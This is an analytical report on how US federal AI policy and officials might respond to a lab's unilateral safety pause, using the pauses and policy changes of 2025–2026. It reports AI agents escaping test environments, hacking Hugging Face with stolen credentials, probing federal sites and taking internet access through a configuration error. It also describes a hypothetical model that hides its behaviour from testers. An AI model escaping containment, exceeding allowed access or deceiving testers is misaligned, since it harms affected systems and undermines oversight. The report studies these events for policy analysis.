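# How governments might respond to an AI lab's safety pause by backing its rivals

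## The claim and the steps it depends on

In a safety pause, an AI developer temporarily stops training or developing its most capable models because it judges the risk too high. People disagree about what a government would do if one company paused alone. One prediction is that officials would see the pause as a loss of national competitiveness, above all against China, rather than as a warning. They would then move contracts, computing power or political backing to companies that kept going. As a result, AI development would continue about as fast as before, or faster, with a less cautious company in the lead.

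*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, sets out the opposite hope. Its author expects that a three-month halt by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow and would get politicians' attention. As a precedent, the author notes that after Anthropic held back a model called Mythos in early 2026, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency called for a German AI safety institute.

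A hypothetical case illustrates the gloomier prediction. A lab in San Francisco is two months ahead of its nearest American rival. Halfway through a training run, its staff find that the new model hides what it is doing from its testers, and the lab stops the run for three months. It briefs officials and expects them to ask the other developers for the same checks. The officials conclude instead that an American company has dropped out of a race. Within weeks, one department gives the rival a contract that the lab had expected to win, and another hurries through a permit for the rival's next data centre. If the rival then reaches the halted model's level sooner than the lab would have done without stopping, the pause, which was meant to delay that level of capability, has brought it forward.

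### Developers, compute and the race with China

A frontier developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In the United States these are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training starts with pretraining, the long and costly stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from large amounts of data, and later stages shape its behaviour. Every stage needs compute, meaning the chips, data centres and running time used to train and operate models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic alone entered compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

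Labs sell both governments and companies access to models for writing, programming and analysis. Some of their government work is more sensitive. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the think tank the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a June 2026 report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, for offensive cyber operations.

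Besides being a customer, a government grants permits for data centres and power lines, decides which technology may cross the border, and can bar a supplier from public work. In the same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) says the ban lasted a couple of weeks and that the White House had to use export-control law because the country has no safety law specific to AI.

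The prediction depends on what this report calls race framing, the view that AI policy is above all a contest with China in which any slowdown at home counts as a loss.

Garekar reports that President Trump said in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an academic paper, coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy that follows from this view, under which a state should constrain its own developers as little as possible to outrun its adversary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) disputes the premise, arguing that the stronger versions of the race story come almost entirely from the West and that the actual race is between companies headquartered mostly in the United States.

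If that is right, one American lab's pause does little to set the United States back, since another American lab takes the lead. An official who cares only about beating China then has no pressing reason to act. Race framing leads to redirected support only if officials also think that the remaining labs need help or that other labs will pause too. Redirected support means contracts, compute, sites, permits or political backing that a government moves from a developer that holds back to one that continues.

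### The six steps

For the prediction to come true in full, six things must happen in order:

1. A lab halts work on its most capable models.
2. Officials read the halt as lost competitiveness.
3. They have a lever that can help a rival.
4. They use it for a rival, and do so because of the halt.
5. The rival turns the help into faster progress.
6. That gain outweighs the slowdown that the pause produced.

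The claim depends on every step holding, so it can be unlikely even if each step is likely. If each of the six steps had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold would be about 26 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and the outcome could still matter if only some of the steps held. Redirected support would hurt the lab that paused, and might deter others from pausing, even if it never sped up the rival.

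The pause may be small or hard to detect. When Anthropic put off pretraining its next model in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was "at least six weeks" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Smaller-scale research inside the company continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A hostile blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The objection is fair, and officials cannot react to a pause they cannot detect. A longer pause may not happen. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, though he says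 Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If the other labs join the pause, officials will have no domestic rival to back.

Officials may also interpret a pause in ways unrelated to competitiveness. Some may believe the lab's warning, while others may suspect self-interest. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, wrote in September 2026 that labs wanting to slow down were not acting purely out of altruism, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to product-liability claims. One commenter on the LessWrong post expected that politicians would dismiss withholding a model, on its own, as arrogance or hype. An official who thinks a pause is a publicity stunt won't see a loss of competitiveness to make up for.

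A government may be able to hurt one company without being able to speed up another. The export order of June 2026 took two Anthropic models away from users, but it didn't give any other company more chips. To help a rival, officials need money they are free to spend, a contract they have yet to award, or land, electricity and permits they can grant quickly. They may have none of these during the few months a pause lasts.

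Governments may also have the means to back a rival but not use them. A lab that halts training continues to serve its existing models, so an agency that relies on them has no gap to fill. Or the rival may have been due to win the contract anyway, in which case the pause did not cause the award. In real cases, it is easy to mistake such a contract for a response to the pause, because a contract and a lab's act of caution can fall in the same month for unrelated reasons.

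Government help then has to address whatever limits the rival's progress. A government contract brings revenue, but its users' requests also occupy chips that could have been used for training. An illustrative contract of $200 million is less than 0.05 per cent of the value of compute agreements of $517 billion. Data centres matter more, but they usually take many months to build.

The final comparison depends on the halting lab's lead over its nearest rival (*g* months), the length of its pause (*p* months), and the extra progress that the help gives the rival (*s* months). The pause delays the frontier by *p* or *g* − *s* months, whichever is smaller. In the made-up case, *p* is three and *g* is two. Without help, the rival reaches the halted model's level two months after the lab would have, so the frontier is delayed by two months. If the help gives the rival one month of extra progress,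 the delay falls to one month. The help brings the frontier forward only if it gives the rival more than two months, the whole of the original gap. Amodei says that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so this threshold may be low. If the lab that pauses was not in front, its pause does not delay the frontier, and any help to the leader brings the frontier forward.

This counts only speed. A pause that gains no time could still help if the lab learns something about safety that others adopt, and one that gains two months could do harm if the new leader takes fewer precautions.

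### Three kinds of restraint

Labs have held back in three ways, only one of which is a safety pause. The first is to halt training, which OpenAI did in September 2026 and Anthropic did in November, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). The second is to finish a model but withhold its release, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The third is to sell a model under a contract that forbids certain uses, such as mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's insistence on such limits led to its exclusion from Pentagon work.

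Refused uses, training halts and withheld releases affect the government differently. When a lab refuses a use, an agency loses something it wants now from an existing model, so it has an obvious reason to look for another supplier. A training halt takes away only a future model. A withheld release may not affect the government at all, because the lab can still show the model to officials or chosen partners. An agency would therefore probably treat a lab that merely stopped a training run less harshly than the Pentagon's conduct suggests. However, a calm response to a six-week delay is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a year-long halt.

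The effect on rivals also depends on the kind of pause. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes limits on compute or research methods, which slow the growth of capabilities, from longer waits before release, which do not. Chinese labs make part of their progress by learning from public American models, which the article calls "drafting", after the way a cyclist rides in another's slipstream. When American labs delay releases, Chinese labs have less to learn from, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change. If American labs halt training, the United States loses a substantial part of its lead, though by the article's estimate probably not all of it.

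The three also send different signals. Another commenter on the LessWrong post thought that holding back Mythos worked because the concerns were specific and easy to understand. The commenter thought a pause over vaguer fears, followed by a restart without much progress, would persuade fewer people.

### Four responses and two channels

A government can punish the lab, reward its rivals, do nothing, or support the pause. Punishment alone would not confirm the prediction, because if officials cancel the lab's contracts without hiring a replacement, the lab loses revenue but its rivals don't move any faster. In practice, punishment and reward often go together, because an agency that drops a supplier usually still needs the work done.

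Some senior US officials have favored doing nothing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on television in September 2026 that a company that truly believes its technology is unsafe can just stop, without anyone forcing it to. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed his remarks from Business Insider in *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026).

A government could support the pause by checking the lab's evidence and pressing other developers to match the halt, or by writing the restraint into law. The objection, again based on race framing, is that a government that restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign programme. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes this point in discussing pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI across several companies or countries. The paper examines one proposed answer, a pause that the United States and China would both observe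 and verify, so that neither side gives up progress to the other.

Parts of one government can respond differently at the same time. In June 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly working with the National Security Agency while the Commerce Department was restricting the company's models.

Rivals can also gain through the market, without help from officials, as customers, investors and staff move to the companies that keep releasing better models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Anthropic's concession that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". The quote appears in a discussion of *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI systems that help to build their successors. *Who Can Say No?* argues that a company that stops alone may throw away years of effort and fall behind its rivals without making anyone safer. Tech Trenches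 quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos.

Investors do not always react badly to a short delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced the November postponement, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report on WPXI. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay.

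The state channel requires officials to decide to back a rival. A rival can overtake a paused lab without any such decision, and a lost government contract may not show one either, since an agency might switch, as any customer might, because the rival's model has become better. The prediction counts support as redirected only when officials give a rival work, compute or backing that it would not have won on price and quality alone.

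## How US federal AI policy turned from safety to American leadership

When a lab tells officials that it has stopped training a model, they will interpret the news partly through the president's AI policies. President Trump rewrote those policies between January 2025 and June 2026, and in doing so made it official policy to treat AI development as a race.

He did most of the rewriting through executive orders, which are instructions from the president to federal agencies. An order binds a company only where an existing law lets an agency impose duties on it. An order can also remove a duty that companies had to meet, and a later president can cancel the order. Speeches, press statements and action plans do not change legal duties, although officials may still follow them.

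### What the 2023 order required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president give orders to industry for national defence, he told the Commerce Secretary to require reports from any company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

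Companies had to report any training under way or planned, who held the finished model's parameters and how the parameters were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Until the government wrote guidance on these tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

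The duty applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations per second had to report the clusters' location and capacity. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

These rules would have covered the imaginary San Francisco lab whose new model hid its behaviour from testers, if its training run was large enough. The lab would have had to disclose the run and the test results, and its halt would have shown up as a change of plan. But the reporting section did not require Commerce to act on an alarming report, such as by asking rival labs to run the same test, so the government would have had to decide for itself how to respond.

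Biden's order also covered more than safety. He put safety and security first among eight principles, which included competition, workers, civil rights and privacy. He wanted American leadership too, writing that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead", but he counted building safeguards as part of leading and promised to work on safety with other nations, including competitors.

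The AI Safety Institute, an office in the Commerce Department, did the technical work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the institute's focus as understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and advising on how to reduce them. The government's testing of models before release, which relies on voluntary agreements with developers, began in the same period, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

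### January 2025: one duty removed, one aim declared

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation is section 2(ggg) in a long list of cancelled orders, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. It removed the presidential instruction behind the reporting duties, which made it the most important legal change of the period for a lab's safety warnings.

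Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump told three advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered the new policy. He also gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI, and asked for an action plan within 180 days.

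The January order uses the word "safe" only in the title of the order it replaced, and it does not mention China. It bound only the government. It required agencies to check their own earlier actions against the goal of dominance, but did not assign anyone to judge whether a private company was training models fast enough. An official who wanted a reason to help a paused lab's rival could cite the order's policy sentence, but would need authority from some other law to provide money or a contract.

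### Vance in Paris

Vice President JD Vance made the best-known statement of the new policy on 11 February 2025, at an international AI summit in Paris. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He told the audience that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", but by building power plants and chip factories. Deseret News (2025), citing Reuters, reported that he also refused to sign the summit's final statement; Britain did not sign either.

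None of this changed any law, but the speech shows better than the January order how an official might interpret a lab's warning. Vance argued that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, leaders should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. A lab that pauses and then asks the government to impose the same checks on its competitors invites that suspicion. It would be harder to accuse of self-interest if it asked for nothing, because the pause would disadvantage only that lab.

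Vance came closest to treating restraint as a loss in his closing story, about a sabre that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but tools of liberty in the right ones, and that if countries chose to hold themselves back on AI, they would change the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. He was talking about national policy, which differs from one company's decision to stop a training run. He also said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window".

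Vance also promised that American law would keep "big tech, little tech and all other developers on a level playing field". Taken literally, that promise counts against moving support from a cautious lab to a favoured competitor. Like the rest of the speech, it has no legal force, but it shows that the administration's case for deregulation in early 2025 did not include favouring one American lab over others. Vance warned against authoritarian regimes that steal AI and export cheap, subsidised surveillance and telecoms equipment, but he did not name China.

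### The institute's new name and tasks

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and he promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint does not fit the office well, because Biden's order had asked the institute's parent, Commerce's standards agency, for guidelines and best practices, and developers chose whether to submit their models for testing.

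CAISI stayed inside the standards agency, and its job still included much of its earlier work, such as voluntary agreements with developers and tests of whether their models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. Lutnick also gave it tasks suited to a race between countries: comparing American systems with those of adversaries, assessing the state of international AI competition, looking for hidden backdoors in adversaries' models, and opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

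Observers disagreed about how much had changed. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's article for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a comment welcoming the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a turn from long-term risk reduction and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. The list of tasks supports the claim of continuity on cyber and weapons testing, but Carvao has the better case on risks that are harder to demonstrate.

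Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Biden's order had explicitly covered models that evade human control through deception. Lutnick's wording doesn't forbid CAISI from studying such behaviour in an American model, but he mentioned covert, malicious behaviour only when discussing adversaries' systems. If a lab paused because its model had found a way to hack into power stations, the risk would fall under cybersecurity. But a lab that paused because its model seemed to behave well only when watched might first have to persuade CAISI's staff that the risk was demonstrable.

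### The Action Plan

By July 2025, the Trump administration had gone beyond saying that America should lead in AI and was describing a race that someone else could win. This framing is plainest in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, released that month, which Trump had ordered in January. Its introduction, signed by Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, calls the document a "roadmap to victory". The White House's AI website describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance".

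Yet the plan also includes a good deal of safety research. Its first part has fifteen headings, starting with the removal of red tape. The tenth is on interpretability, control and robustness, which means working out why a model produces its answers, keeping it within set limits, and making it hold up under attack. The eleventh is on testing. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would run a programme on these problems with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, and CAISI would help write guidelines for federal agencies that evaluate AI systems.

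The plan justified the research on military grounds. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the plan cited the difficulty of using unpredictable AI in high-stakes national security work. A lab that paused because it could no longer predict its model's behaviour would be reporting the problem the research was meant to solve.

The plan also kept biosecurity measures, recommending that institutions with federal research funding get synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party positions, which has more to do with competing with China than with preventing accidents.

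Americans for Responsible Innovation described investment in interpretability, control and robustness as the heart of the plan, which overstated its place as one of fifteen headings. Agencies also needed money and staff to carry out the plan's recommendations. Raj Korpan, writing for Brookings, objected that the administration was gutting the National Science Foundation while relying on it for much of the work, including research into trustworthy and interpretable AI. On the day the plan came out, Trump signed three AI orders. They covered exports of American AI, faster permits for data centres, and ideological bias in the models that the government buys, but not research on controlling AI.

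### The order against state AI laws

With the federal reporting duties gone, the states were the main source of binding rules for frontier developers. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that among other things told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override a state law, so the laws remained in force while the administration looked for ways to remove them.

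The administration acted on the order. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. By June 2026, members of both parties had also drafted a bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. In the Colorado case, the federal government took a developer's side against a regulator, which is a kind of political backing, but it was not redirected support because the dispute had nothing to do with another lab's pause.

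The order matters for safety pauses because some states require the kind of disclosure that the federal government had dropped. California's frontier-model law, for example, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. If Congress overrode that law without passing a federal substitute, a lab that paused could still volunteer its findings, but fewer officials would be entitled to receive them.

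### Voluntary review in June 2026

The last of these documents, an executive order on reviewing new AI models, moved some way back towards oversight. Trump had planned to sign it at a ceremony on 21 May 2026 but cancelled. According to PBS News, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and everyone else and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". The cancellation reportedly followed calls from Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The revised version Trump signed on 2 June cut the proposed review period from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

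This episode is the best evidence from the period that framing AI as a race changed a policy, since the president gave the lead over China as his reason for holding back the earlier draft. It also shows that the framing had limits, because he signed a weaker order when he could have dropped it altogether.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the final terms of Executive Order 14409. Officials had 60 days to create a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may request this decision while a model is still in development. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The order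 expressly rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence or permit.

Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, call the order a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach. They note that it gives the NSA and the Treasury central roles. The government acted more forcefully later that month, when it temporarily banned two Anthropic models.

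The review does little for a lab that stops in the middle of training, because its timing depends on a planned release and a halted model may have no release date. The order could even give officials a reason to regret a lab's caution. Trump wanted the best and most secure technology "deployed rapidly" against threats, and he told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The officials running that programme would see a lab that withheld such a model as keeping a defensive tool from those institutions.

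### Does "from safety to dominance" fit?

The phrase "from safety to American leadership" fits the change in the government's stated goal. Biden's order began from the need to manage risk, and Trump's January order from the need to stay ahead. The phrase is less accurate about what the government does, as a comparison of three of the documents shows.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | CAISI's tasks, 2025 | Trump's review order, 2026 |
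|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers report to the government? | Yes, above a size threshold | No | No |
| Cyberattacks | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Models that evade human control | Covered | Not named | Not named |
| Discrimination and privacy | Covered | Not named | Not named |
| Office in charge | Commerce | CAISI, within Commerce | NSA, Treasury and Homeland Security |

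Testing for weapons and cyber risks continued after the change of president, and by 2026 the NSA had a formal part in it. But federal policy had moved from compulsory reporting on many risks to voluntary testing for security threats, and it no longer covered most risks that do not resemble an enemy attack. That description of the change is more accurate than "from safety to American leadership".

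The shift could make Washington either more or less likely to back a paused lab's rivals. Officials who see AI mainly as a national security matter may take a warning about cyberweapons very seriously, but they may also be quicker to see a delay as helping China.

### Where a lab's warning would go

Under the federal policies in place by June 2026, a lab that halted training would most naturally contact CAISI, which Lutnick had named as industry's primary point of contact in government for testing and joint research. If the danger lay in the model's hacking ability, there would be a case for telling the NSA too. If the model had found a specific software flaw, the lab could report it to a clearing house that Trump ordered the Treasury in June to form, with help from the NSA and Homeland Security, to check such flaws and coordinate repairs. No federal order required the lab to contact any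 of them.

These policies also did not direct the recipient to treat the warning as evidence of danger. CAISI could offer to test the model, but it had no deadline for doing so, no standard for deciding whether the lab was right, and no instruction to ask other developers whether their models behaved the same way. Trump's order provided for sharing the NSA's cyber test results with developers "as appropriate", so a finding about hacking might reach a rival lab, but there was no similar arrangement for a finding that a model had deceived its testers.

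The same policies did not direct officials to treat a halt as lost competitiveness either. The government openly described AI as a race, but no rule turned that view into a procedure for responding to a pause. Officials would therefore have to judge for themselves whether a halt was a setback for the country, which is the second step of the prediction. CAISI's staff might see reasons for either view, since they have to evaluate national security risks in American models and also report on how the United States compares with its competitors.

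## How Washington answered the pauses and slowdown calls of 2026

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their work several times. In September, the heads of several labs also asked for an industry-wide slowdown. Washington had to respond to both, as well as to a series of break-ins by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own through software tools. These responses are the most direct evidence available on whether the US government would back a paused lab's rivals.

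| Restraint | What stopped | Length | Over by early December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | One stage of training for its newest models | Two weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI, summer | Its largest planned training run of that kind | Until 28 August | Yes |
| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk training and outside cyber tests | Several weeks | Unclear |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Yes |
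| OpenAI, September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Up to two months | A newer version replaced it |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No |

### What the labs stopped, and why

OpenAI's summer halt followed a break-in by its own agents. In July, they escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. KTVU reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers.

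OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

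OpenAI was also cautious because early tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the level of hacking ability the company calls Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The company delayed its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until engineers had moved them to more secure systems.

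OpenAI halted only one kind of training. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Beyond the lost training time, the company reported delays to its frontier research, and its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. OpenAI announced the two-week pause only after it had ended, so unless the company had told officials privately, they had no chance to respond while it lasted.

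The September pause is harder to explain because the press and OpenAI gave different causes. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news report, says the decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one incident, agents found developer keys that gave access to data at the Department of Education, but they collected only public information. The research lab Transluce said agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to break into one of the department's sites. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no sign of harm to its site or database.

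KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the same two events in its headline. OpenAI later pointed to a newer incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. Training restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause at 20 September, five days before the public heard about either the pause or the probing of government sites. The summer incidents therefore probably did not cause the pause, even though both became news on the same day.

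During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They succeeded in some places, and the company fixed the flaws they had used. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on. The pause therefore produced at least one finding that protected people outside the company. Earlier in the year, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they said in October that they had not verified the fixes.

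While training was still halted, OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release, but this did not keep the company from the frontier for long. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) shows that the company was offering Astra 6.2 by 2 December. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi calls that version the latest frontier model, though he found it less useful than its predecessors in some ways.

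Anthropic's summer halt also followed hacking by its own model. In late July the company said that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Its staff had discovered the hacks by reviewing 141,000 test runs. On 31 August it wrote that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

The delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it. Amodei said the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard and would extend the delay if safety progress by January was not good enough. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following them, according to UA.News.

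Anthropic added two other limits. It would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build the next one, as UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

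Anthropic's November delay best matches the prediction, which concerns a lab that stops as a precaution. Officials could see OpenAI's pauses as responses to an accident, but they could not explain Anthropic's delay that way.

### What officials said about a lab stopping alone

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, made the plainest statement on 13 September, addressing labs that found their own unreleased models frightening. "I support your decision to be responsible," he wrote in a post that Garekar quotes. "But stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took much the same position.

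Both men were responding to labs that wanted a general slowdown, not to a particular halt. Their remarks still give some reason to doubt the prediction. If officials regard stopping as a company's own business, they have no obvious reason to treat a halt as a national emergency that requires helping a competitor. But neither promised that the government would hold rivals back, or that a lab would keep its contracts if it fell behind.

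Sacks's position also depends on where the danger comes from. The threat of liability gives a lab a selfish reason to guard against harm from its own model. That incentive works less well against the risk that some lab will eventually build a model nobody can control. One company's pause does not remove that danger while others continue, which is why Amodei said voluntary action by a single company would not be enough.

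OpenAI's September pause was public knowledge for six days, from 25 September to 1 October. On 29 September, Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and signed an agreement with their companies, and NDTV Profit listed OpenAI among the signatories. The White House did not exclude OpenAI for pausing, but this is weak evidence of the government's attitude to pauses, because an invitation is easy for a president to extend.

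It is too early to say much about Washington's response to Anthropic's November delay. The Associated Press report on WPXI quotes no federal official reacting to it. Officials may have had nothing to say about a six-week postponement, or they may have been waiting to see whether it would be extended.

### What they said about everyone slowing down

Officials were much more hostile to a joint slowdown, which Amodei proposed on 12 September along with outside scrutiny of the labs. According to Garekar, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement.

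Trump rejected the proposal within days. He said that whoever wins AI wins, and added that the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. In a phone call to an industry conference on 14 September, he said of the labs' concerns, "It's a hoax." He also asked when business leaders had ever requested regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

Trump made two arguments, one about a race and the other that the danger was a hoax. Only the first supports the prediction that a government would back a paused lab's rivals. An official who believed only the second could reasonably ignore the lab and let it lose business to competitors.

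Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", by which he meant using rules to lock in an early lead over newer competitors. On the same day, he defended a lab's right to slow down by itself. So the same official could approve of a pause and attack the company for asking others to join it. In November, Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay that also proposed legislation, which will make it hard to tell whether any later reaction is aimed at the delay or the legislation.

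Two large companies sided with the White House, at least in part. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. Like Sacks, he accepted restraint as long as each company chose it voluntarily. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia designs the chips used by most AI developers, went further and dismissed the risks as overblown. Trump had phoned in to Huang's conference appearance. Sacks had accused the labs of acting in their own interest, but Huang has an interest too, since a slowdown in training could reduce demand for chips.

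If OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all slowed down together, Meta would be the most obvious American company for the government to back. But Meta had just delayed a model of its own, so it was not clearly a lab that would keep going while the others slowed down.

By late September the White House and its supporters had few allies in insisting that AI development speed up without ground rules from governments, according to Gold's opinion piece *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026). Four days after it appeared, Trump signed a safety agreement with the labs.

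### What the government did about the break-ins

Most of the government's actions, as opposed to officials' statements, concerned the break-ins. Two investigations put pressure on the labs. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that this inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it cannot have been a response to OpenAI's pauses. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the attack in early September.

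Both probes could take up the labs' money and time. But neither punished a lab for stopping, and the FTC's probe covered the whole industry, so it did not favor companies that had kept training.

The 29 September agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's current term for AI. The Associated Press reported that its signatories committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei says it also advocated steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a lab with the access of an employee. A lab could adopt all of these checks without training its models more slowly.

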